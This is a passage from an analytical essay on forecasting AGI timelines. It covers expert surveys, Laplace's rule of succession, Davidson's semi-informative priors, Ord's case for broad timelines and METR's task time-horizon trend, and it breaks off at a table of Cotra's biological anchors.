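They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, using the original definition, and got 49 usable answers. The group's date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people this could be chance. The 289 new respondents, who were given a definition that was easier to meet, gave 2060. An earlier date for the easier milestone is what we would expect if respondents were paying attention to the definition, although this difference could also be chance.

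The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group of 264 experts and superforecasters the same question twice, nine months apart, though the question was about AI's effect on society by 2040 rather than the date of AGI. Participants spread their probability over a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average forecast rose by 0.20 of a level among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised their forecasts by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level.

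Most people's views were therefore stable enough for them to give roughly the same answer again. But a whole level is a big change, and some panellists came to expect much less of AI in the same months that others came to expect much more. They may have interpreted the same news differently, or their answers may vary from day to day. Asking them again after two weeks, when little had happened, would help distinguish between these explanations.

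The institute also collects panellists' written reasons, and in 2026 it asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. If a panellist names an obstacle and it later disappears, she should forecast an earlier date for AGI. Anyone with her previous answers could check whether she did.

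## What to believe about timing without a model one trusts

Someone who finds that her AGI date isn't based on a model of progress still needs some view about timing. Ignorance justifies a wide distribution, with some probability on the next few years, some on the decades after that, and some on much later or never. People often mistakenly treat ignorance as evidence for a particular date, either a late one because nobody knows how to build AGI or an early one because nobody can name an obstacle.

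### Position, speed and destination

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky guessed that the best forecasters of past breakthroughs probably said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both when the breakthrough was a day away and when it was decades away. He named no such forecasters, and nobody could score the phrase for accuracy, since it fits both a one-in-ten and a one-in-a-million chance of a breakthrough tomorrow. But his view that experts can see only a year or two ahead counts as much against being sure that AGI will arrive in five years as against being sure that it will take fifty.

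A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that the range should be wide because we know roughly how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, but not how much further it has to go to reach AGI. Finding that out would take a detailed understanding of how AGI works. Similarly, a driver doing 100 km/h who knows only that the next town is between 50 and 5,000 km ahead could take anywhere from half an hour to about two days to arrive.

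The comparison needs correcting because AI doesn't progress at a constant speed. On Ana's curve, making the destination 1,200 times further away delayed AGI by only six years. So not knowing how far away AGI is spreads a forecast over decades only if the forecaster also doubts that progress will stay this fast, or that the current approach leads to AGI at all. Both doubts seem reasonable, and LeCun and Benson-Tilsen hold the second.

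The commenter concluded that AGI has a significant chance of arriving within two to five years. Two forecasters could each fairly claim to assume almost nothing and still disagree about how large that chance is. One who gives equal probability to each doubling of the wait puts about a third on the next five years, while one who spreads probability evenly over a century puts less than 5% on them.

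### Seventy failures

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every value of that chance is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before she began to count.

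For AGI, we can count each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, as a failed trial. After 70 failures, the chance of success next year is 1/72. If that year fails too, the chance for the following year is 1/73, and so on. The chance of ten more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

which leaves 10/81, or about 12%, for AGI within ten years. In general, after n failures the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

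A forecaster can instead apply the same rule to units of research effort, such as one year's work by one researcher. If researchers have put in 500,000 of these units since 1956 and will put in another 500,000 over the next decade, the chance of AGI within the decade is 500,000/1,000,001, or just under 50%. Any other large total that doubles over the decade gives almost the same answer. The probability is four times as high as before, although the rule and the record of failure are the same.

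The estimate depends on how large the next decade is compared with everything before it, not on the size of the units. Counting months instead of years gives 120/961, which is still about 12%. Counting years assumes that AGI was as likely to arrive in 1960, when there were only a handful of researchers, as in a year with many thousands of them. If we count researcher-years instead, we assume that every researcher has the same chance of success, however much work came before. Both are assumptions about what drives progress, so choosing what counts as a trial already involves choosing a simple model.

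### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out this approach at length for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, before he built an explicit model of AI takeoff. (A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence in question.) He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on how much time, research and computation had gone into AI, and on whether AGI existed yet. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost.

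He rejected counting each researcher-year as a trial. If the number of researchers keeps growing exponentially, this method gives the same high chance of success for next year even after a thousand years of failure. He preferred to count each 1% increase in total research to date as a trial, which makes about 70 trials per doubling. If cumulative effort has doubled every decade since 1956, there have been about 490 failures and the next decade brings 70 more trials, so Laplace's rule gives 12% again.

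Davidson derived this choice from a standard economic model of research. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. Then

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ describes how earlier progress affects later work. A positive φ means that progress makes researchers more productive, and a negative one means that new ideas get harder to find. As long as φ is below 1, which he thought the history of research supports, each 1% increase in total research raises A by a fixed percentage. (With φ at 0.5, it is about 2%.) He then assumed that each 1% rise in A is equally likely to produce AGI. Someone who thinks that later advances count for more, or less, would have to choose a different trial.

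His main complaint about Laplace's rule was that it starts too high. Researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 who used it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and someone in 1956 would have known it. He therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds, and estimated it from comparable cases. He listed 11 big goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. He also looked at how often technology transforms work and society, and at how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open. He thought all these arguments were fairly weak, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. His best guess was 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success in the first century.

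The starting figure changes the answer even more than the choice of trial does. With a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success within m further trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). After 70 years of failure, three people who all claim to know nothing about how AI works could arrive at these forecasts:

| What counts as a trial | Chance on the first trial | Chance of AGI within ten years | Median |
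|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year, with cumulative effort doubling each decade | 1/2 | Just under 50% | About 2036 |
| One calendar year | 1/2 | 12% | 2097 |
| One calendar year | 1/300 | 2.6% | 2395 |

Davidson estimated the probability, as of the end of 2020, that AGI would arrive by the end of 2036. His central estimate was 4% with calendar years as trials, 8% with increases in research, and 15% with increases in the computation used for the largest training run. The research estimate was higher than the calendar-year one because AI research had been growing at about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for American research as a whole. The computation estimate was higher still because computation was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it. He gave the three equal weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reached 8% by 2036, with a plausible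 range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. The resulting distribution reaches a 10% chance of AGI in about 2044 and 50% only after 2100, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022).

The late median is a weak reason to be confident that AGI is far off. It comes mostly from the first-trial probability, which Davidson thought reasonable people could change by a factor of three or more in either direction. It also comes from leaving out everything that AI systems can do. He offered the result as a starting point, to which people would add such evidence. In 2021 he thought the evidence should lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, because the systems of the time were so far from it. Someone who adds the evidence of 2026, which includes proofs of new theorems, could well raise that chance instead.

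Some of his inputs are also out of date. He calculated that his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, and it had not. But he also assumed that the largest training run of 2036 would use roughly 22,000 times as much computation as GPT-3. At the growth rate Demski used, 3.55-fold a year, training runs would reach that size in about 2028, so there would be many more trials before 2036.

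### How much seventy years of failure should count

In Davidson's framework, seventy years of failed attempts are not enough on their own to rule out AGI soon, though sceptics sometimes argue that they are. Someone who starts with a yearly chance of 1/300 lowers it to 1/364 after 64 years of failure, and her chance of AGI in the next 16 years falls from 5.1% to 4.2%. The change is small because she already expected the work to take centuries. Someone who starts at 1/2 drops to 1/66, but still gives the same 16 years about 20%. To get far below 5%, a forecaster must have thought before research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures lower forecasts more for people who started out expecting AGI very soon. Davidson found that even optimistic starting points usually give a chance of AGI by 2036 below 15%, unless the forecaster starts counting late, for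 example in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable.

A claim about what is missing can make the far view much stronger. Suppose AGI needs several independent achievements and three of them are still missing after 64 years. Laplace's rule gives each one a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all three by then is 0.8%. Davidson deliberately left such claims out of his main estimate because someone in isolation couldn't know how many achievements remained. Anyone who uses the 0.8% figure is no longer arguing from ignorance and has to defend both the list of achievements and the assumption that they are independent, as the forecaster with ten missing abilities did.

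A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because the idea of a "first trial" at AGI makes no sense, and neither does giving it a probability. The objection is partly right, since nobody in 1957 was running an experiment that might have produced AGI. Davidson replied to similar objections that the method doesn't need trials, because a forecaster can treat the result directly as a distribution over how much time or effort AGI will take. He also tried versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after about fifty years they agreed with the simple version to within a factor of two, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow that it may be only one. These replies answer the objection about trials better than the one about the probability, which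 still has to come from loose analogies.

### The case for broad timelines

People who know much more than Davidson's hermit may still be unable to narrow the range. Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His main reason is that well-informed people disagree, and they come from different fields with evidence that no one person can judge. Someone who holds a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that the people who disagree with her see the matter more clearly.

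His other reason is that the experts' own distributions are broad. Kokotajlo is famous for expecting AGI soon. Ord reproduced his forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by 2028, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the forecast by American presidential term, with 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

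The argument from disagreement is weaker if the experts copy one another or go by feel, as the surveys suggest many do. Combining many forecasts made without models is no substitute for one made with a model. But this is no reason to narrow the range, because it also makes any agreement among the experts weaker evidence. Someone with a tested model could reasonably be more confident than Ord if she could show that it had correctly forecast something her rivals' models got wrong.

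A forecaster with a broad distribution over AGI dates shouldn't pick one date and act as if it were certain. Ord compared this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. The forecaster also has to update her distribution as the years pass. If she gives AGI a 20% chance within five years and it doesn't arrive in that time, she should multiply the probability of every later date by 1.25, even if she has learned nothing else.

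### Working on early dates without believing in them

One of Ord's readers agreed with most of this but thought most people trying to make AI go well should still concentrate on early dates. The reader argued that fewer people are prepared for an early arrival, that the danger is greater, and that it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like the present one. The reader also gave AI research and development a 50% chance of being fully automated within five years, but the other reasons do not depend on this forecast.

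Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and that her work would do five times as much good if it does than if it doesn't. The early case contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the expected value of her work, and the later case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. She should plan for an early arrival while still believing it is 80% likely not to happen. If a colleague persuades her that her work would do ten times as much good in the early case as in the later one, she has a stronger reason to hurry, but her estimate should stay at 20%.

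Whether work counts for more if AGI comes early depends on the kind of work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares how much good people could do on short and long timelines, without considering how likely each is. It concludes that efforts to prevent AI from seizing control probably matter most if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. Within that range, researchers who can start now would probably have the most effect if automation comes early, and funders if it comes late. Efforts to improve the future in other ways probably matter most if full automation takes more than ten years. Ord made a similar point about books, which need about five years to have an effect. On his forecast, a new book has a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value.

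People easily confuse the date someone is preparing for with the date they expect. One of the writers of *AI 2027* explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but moving the story to a later year would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft, and they all still found 2027 plausible. Many news outlets still reported the scenario as a precise prediction, and Ord expects critics to treat it as a failed one if 2027 passes quietly.

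## What an explicit model of machine-learning progress has to contain

To narrow the range of possible dates for AGI, a forecaster has to explain how AI will get there from its present abilities, and how fast. A complete model has ten parts. Five are enough to calculate a date: a milestone, a measure of capability, the inputs to progress, a rule that converts inputs into capability, and the level of capability that the milestone requires. Three more cover how that date could change if AI speeds up AI research, AGI turns out to need a new idea, or people deliberately slow AI down. The last two are an allowance for the model's own errors and some predictions about the next year or two that could prove it wrong.

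### A milestone with a test

Two people who disagree about AI should be able to apply the milestone's test in the same way. Otherwise they can't tell whether the forecast came true, and the forecaster can change what she meant as the date approaches. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to be far away should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, but half could be measured in different ways. If coding takes up 60% of researchers' hours and AI does all of it, AI has automated more than half of the hours but may not have made any of the decisions about what to study. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI avoids most of this ambiguity because it specifies the occupations, the share of tasks, the human standard and the cost.

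### A measure that doesn't run out

Most benchmarks are a poor basis for a long forecast because scores can't go above 100%. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Researchers then write a harder test, but they can't compare its scores with those from the old test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that forecasters therefore can't draw a long-term trend line from these scores.

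Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, got round this by measuring capability in human working time, which has no upper limit. This was the origin of METR's time horizons. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a program could score. One of the shortest was to pick out a particular type of file from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. An eight-hour task was to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest took 30 hours.
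2. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and averaged the successful attempts to get each task's length. For 21 tasks they relied on estimates.
3. They ran each AI system about eight times on each task.
4. For each system, they fitted a curve to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. With β at 0.6, a system with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 65% of eight-hour tasks and 35% of 32-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about three hours, which fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

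A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and the chance can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, or roughly every seven months. The table combines two of their results with later METR figures, most of which Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists:

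| System | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | At least 16 hours |

AI time horizons have doubled faster since 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series. The estimate from the old tasks was 109 days for the same period, so changing the tasks shortened it by almost a fifth.

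### Above 16 hours

To measure a system's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few that could set an upper limit on its horizon. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

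A few tasks can also change the result a lot. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best systems of the time, so solving one or two more could lengthen a system's horizon considerably. It also argued that AI companies train their systems on the same kinds of task for commercial reasons. If so, the trend may overstate progress on work that is harder to score and therefore harder to train for.

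*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses public models with a new suite of tasks that METR released in November 2026. The suite has more open-ended and much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and METR had to estimate how long people would need for the new long tasks.

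Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 29% of the 228 tasks in the previous suite had no valid human timing, so METR had used an expert's estimate instead. They also tested whether tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They saw no reason to assume that tasks longer than 30 hours would follow the same pattern as shorter ones. AI could go from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon very quickly if difficulty is also flat over that range, or take years if difficulty rises steeply.

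METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people get the same improvement for their money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure avoids pass-or-fail scoring, but the trial covers only one contest, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

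### Benchmark hours and working hours

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed a small, biased sample of people. The second fault affects the estimated length of the horizons more than their growth rate. If METR's people were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same, so the forecast date would be too early by one doubling time.

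The first fault could matter more. Real tasks rarely come with a program that scores them, and they often involve other people and scarce resources. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness" and found that AI did worse on the messier tasks, though it was improving at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. Newsroom America reports that, as part of the new suite, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

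The best evidence about real work comes from inside OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these four figures gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. This horizon grew nearly as fast as the one METR measures, but it is far shorter.

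The difference in level may come largely from whose working time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI based its estimates on people who knew the work, two of its hours could equal 10 to 36 of METR's. That ratio comes from a small set of problems, so this is only a possible explanation.

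Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. It finds that the horizon for 80% success on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The same fitted curve is consistent with this, since its 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. But the curve is weak evidence here, because it rests on only two success rates per month and 80% lies well outside both. If the pattern is real, the forecast depends heavily on whether the milestone requires AI that succeeds half the time or AI that an employer could leave unsupervised.

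### Inputs, and a rule for what they buy

AI improves because companies use more computing power, employ more researchers and collect better data. METR's trend leaves out these inputs and plots time horizons against date. A model without them, such as Ana's curve, can't estimate the effect of a chip shortage. It also implicitly assumes that the inputs will keep growing as they have. The AI Futures Project expects limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy to slow that growth eventually.

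One input may already be near such a limit. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributes the fast progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies used to devote little computing power to it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. If reinforcement learning starts at 5% of a fixed computing budget and doubles every four months, it takes up the whole budget after about 17 months. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget. The essay predicted that the growth of time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November does not yet show a slowdown.

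The model also needs a rule for how much capability the inputs produce. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year while the horizon doubles every four months. Each doubling of the horizon then takes about 2.15 times as much effective compute. If effective compute later grows only threefold a year, the rule gives a doubling every eight months or so. Without a rule, the forecaster knows that slower growth in compute should delay AGI but can't say by how much.

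The right rule for predicting progress from its inputs is hard to find because the inputs have grown together. Past progress is consistent with a rule that credits nearly all of it to computing power and with one that credits nearly all of it to researchers. The two rules give the same forecast while both inputs keep growing, but a forecaster most needs the right rule when one input slows down, and in that case their forecasts differ.

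### The level that the milestone requires

The simplest model skips the inputs and extends METR's line. It needs a starting horizon, a doubling time D and a required horizon H. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the wait is

D × log₂(H / 16 hours)

Ana used this formula in the first section. The table gives the results for two doubling times, the seven months of the original trend and the four months or so of recent years:

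| Required 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months, spring 2027 | 24 months, spring 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months, summer 2028 | 49 months, spring 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 41 months, summer 2029 | 72 months, spring 2032 |

The same measurements therefore support forecasts of AGI in both spring 2027 and spring 2032. The forecasts differ partly because they assume different doubling times, which METR can measure, and partly because they assume different required horizons, which nobody has measured. This is why Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that people had misread METR's study as evidence for AGI within five years. The study projected when AI would do month-long software tasks, but it didn't show that such an AI would be AGI.

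Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon for two reasons. One was an earlier argument that an AI better than most knowledgeable people at any month-long task would also be better at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. The other was that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might learn the context of a job as they do. Both reasons are plausible, but neither rules out a horizon of a year or ten years. Kwa and colleagues also stressed that their forecast covered only software and research tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude equals 3.3 doublings.

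The requirement also has to specify a success rate and whose month of work is meant. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% makes the requirement about five times as demanding, which adds 2.3 doublings. Using an experienced employee's month instead of a contractor's adds another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, the two changes together delay the date in the first row of the table by a year and a half to more than two years.

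*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates what share of working hours goes into tasks longer than a given length. A forecaster could use this to choose the task length AI must reach, for instance the length at which only 5% of work is too long for the AI. But the answer depends on the rarest and longest tasks. Suppose half of all working hours go into tasks longer than four hours. If that share halves with each tenfold increase in length, it falls to 5% at about 8,400 hours. If it falls by three-quarters each time, it reaches 5% at about 180 hours. The paper takes its task lengths from METR's suite, which METR built to test AI and not to represent anyone's job, and from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, whose lengths experts reported themselves. Neither source provides much evidence about projects that last a year.

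The requirement matters less if the doublings speed up. The AI Futures Project expects this, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the three rows would take about 12, 21 and 26 months. The gap between the first and last rows would shrink from 27 months to 14. METR reports that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 better than a curve with shrinking doubling times.

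People who make missing-ingredient arguments also dispute the requirement. Benson-Tilsen could accept every measurement METR has made and still reject all three rows, because an AI might do the equivalent of ten years of familiar kinds of work without inventing one useful concept. On that view, no horizon on METR's tasks is long enough, and extrapolating the trend can't give a date for AGI.

So far, the evidence sets only a lower limit on the time horizon needed to automate AI research. The best public systems can reportedly do week-long tasks in METR's suite, but OpenAI reports that people remain central to its research, so a one-week horizon is not enough. Each longer horizon that AI reaches without automating the work rules out another row of the table.

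### AI's effect on AI research

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, a model without this feedback gives AGI dates that are too late. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this feedback at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

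Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The scores also come from Anthropic's own version of a capability index.

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may have exaggerated, but the two figures can both be right. If AI makes half of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)). Even infinitely fast AI could only double the speed unless it also helped with the other half. A model therefore has to include which steps AI can't yet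 speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, and how long that will last. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

A forecaster can also count the feedback twice. Recent horizons already reflect AI's help in building the latest systems, so she shouldn't halve the recent doubling time of four months just because AI doubles the speed of research. Only a further increase in AI's contribution should shorten the doubling time. If that contribution rose from a twofold speed-up to a fourfold one and nothing else changed, the doubling time would fall from four months to two.

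### New ideas and deliberate slowdowns

A model that extends a trend assumes that current methods lead to AGI, which LeCun and Benson-Tilsen deny. A forecaster can include their view by giving it a probability, much as Demski split his forecast between two scenarios, but she can't derive that probability from measurements of time horizons.

She should first ask what kind of idea is missing. The training methods behind ChatGPT and the reasoning models appeared during the years METR's series covers, so the trend already reflects the rate at which companies find ideas of that sort. The extra probability is for rarer kinds of ideas.

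Governments and companies might also deliberately slow AI down. The Indian Express reports that Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. A forecaster has to say whether her date allows for a slowdown and what the slowdown would stop. A one-year pause in large training runs might delay AGI by less than a year if researchers keep working on algorithms and factories keep making chips, because companies would restart with better methods and more computing power.

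A forecast can change the chance of a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's plot with helping to build support for one. If people believe a model's forecast that AGI is close, their support for a slowdown could help delay AGI past the forecast date.

### Allowing for error, and ways to be proved wrong

Forecasters often give a range that covers only the errors that are easy to calculate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend line to a working day, week, month and year. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different samples of AI systems to get a range of dates, and warns that the range doesn't include uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. In a broader version of this calculation, Kwa and colleagues (2025) gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for a one-month horizon, with an 80% interval about two years wide. But the interval left out most of their uncertainty,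 which was about whether the results apply to real work and whether the trend would change.

Their estimate depended heavily on which years they fit. When they used only systems from 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in 2027 or earlier. They had little confidence in that version because it rested on seven systems, but recent progress has been closer to it. A forecaster can allow for errors in the trend by running the model with several reasonable trends and reserving some probability that all of them are wrong.

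The forecaster should also say what her model predicts for the near future. *The Customer Is the Builder* runs a similar test on past data, fitting the trend to earlier systems and checking it against later ones. The horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, so it would reach about 45 hours in September if it doubled every four months, or 29 if it doubled every seven. GPT-6 Astra came out that September with a reported horizon of a working week, which favours the faster trend, though METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

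The two trends give 128 hours and 52 hours for March 2027. These differ by a factor of about 2.5, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 13. With measurements that imprecise, a single result in 2027 would hardly distinguish between the trends, and better long tasks would help more than a more sophisticated curve.

Forecasters can test the other parts of a model in the same way if they give numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate is well above that, so Greenblatt has a specific assumption to revise. Someone who had only said that the effect would be modest could claim to have been right. To test the requirement, a forecaster has to predict what job an AI with a given horizon can do, for example that an AI with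 a one-month horizon will run a research project without human help. If AI reaches that horizon and can't do the job, the requirement was too low.

### Which parts have data

| Part | Data | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone with a test | None needed | The forecaster chooses it |
| Measure of capability | Good for software tasks up to about 16 hours, poor beyond | Few long tasks with human timings, and little messy work |
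| Inputs | Good for computing power, poor for researchers and data | People can count chips more easily than the quality of research or training data |
| Rule from inputs to capability | Poor | The inputs grew together |
| Required level | None, except for a lower limit | No AI has reached it |
| AI's effect on AI research | Poor | The companies hold most of the evidence |
| Chance that AGI needs a new idea | None that settles it | Experts disagree about which past ideas to count |
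| Deliberate slowdowns | None | There has been no coordinated global slowdown to learn from |
| Error in the model | Poor | No AGI forecast has yet come true, and few long-range ones have come due |
| Intermediate predictions | Good for short horizons, poor for long ones | New systems arrive often, but the latest measurements are imprecise |

More data will help with some of these parts sooner than others. If METR established that horizons double every four months, the table of dates would still run from spring 2027 to summer 2029. If someone instead established that AGI needs a horizon of one working year, the dates would run from summer 2028 to spring 2030, a slightly narrower range. METR can improve its estimate of the doubling time with each new system, but it can't observe the required horizon until an AI reaches it.

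## How the published models compute a date

Published models have to estimate the requirement for AGI indirectly. Older models estimate how much computation a human brain does, or how much it would take to train something like one, and then calculate when an AI company could afford that much. Newer models set a threshold on a measure of performance, such as time horizon, and extrapolate the trend to find when AI would reach it.

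### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early calculation of this kind in 1988. He compared the retina with computer programs that did similar work, scaled the result up to the size of a brain, and got about 10 trillion operations per second. He then used the trend in computer prices to estimate when a machine that fast would be affordable. According to the AI Futures Project, he predicted human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers, and in 1999 he moved his date to 2040. In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029, and he has kept to that date. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

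The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts were surprisingly good compared with what most people at the time would have said. But Moravec's first date was wrong. By 2008 the fastest supercomputer did about a hundred times his 10 trillion operations per second, but nobody had a program that would make it think. Today such a program would have to come from training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system for a second, so Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation training would take.

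### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wrote her 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, for Open Philanthropy. She was forecasting AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, and she asked how many floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic of a training run, it would take to train it with the algorithms of 2020. Biology suggested several answers, which she called anchors, and she gave each one a probability:

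| Anchor | What it counts | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on examples that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples that last hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples that last weeks or years | 15% |
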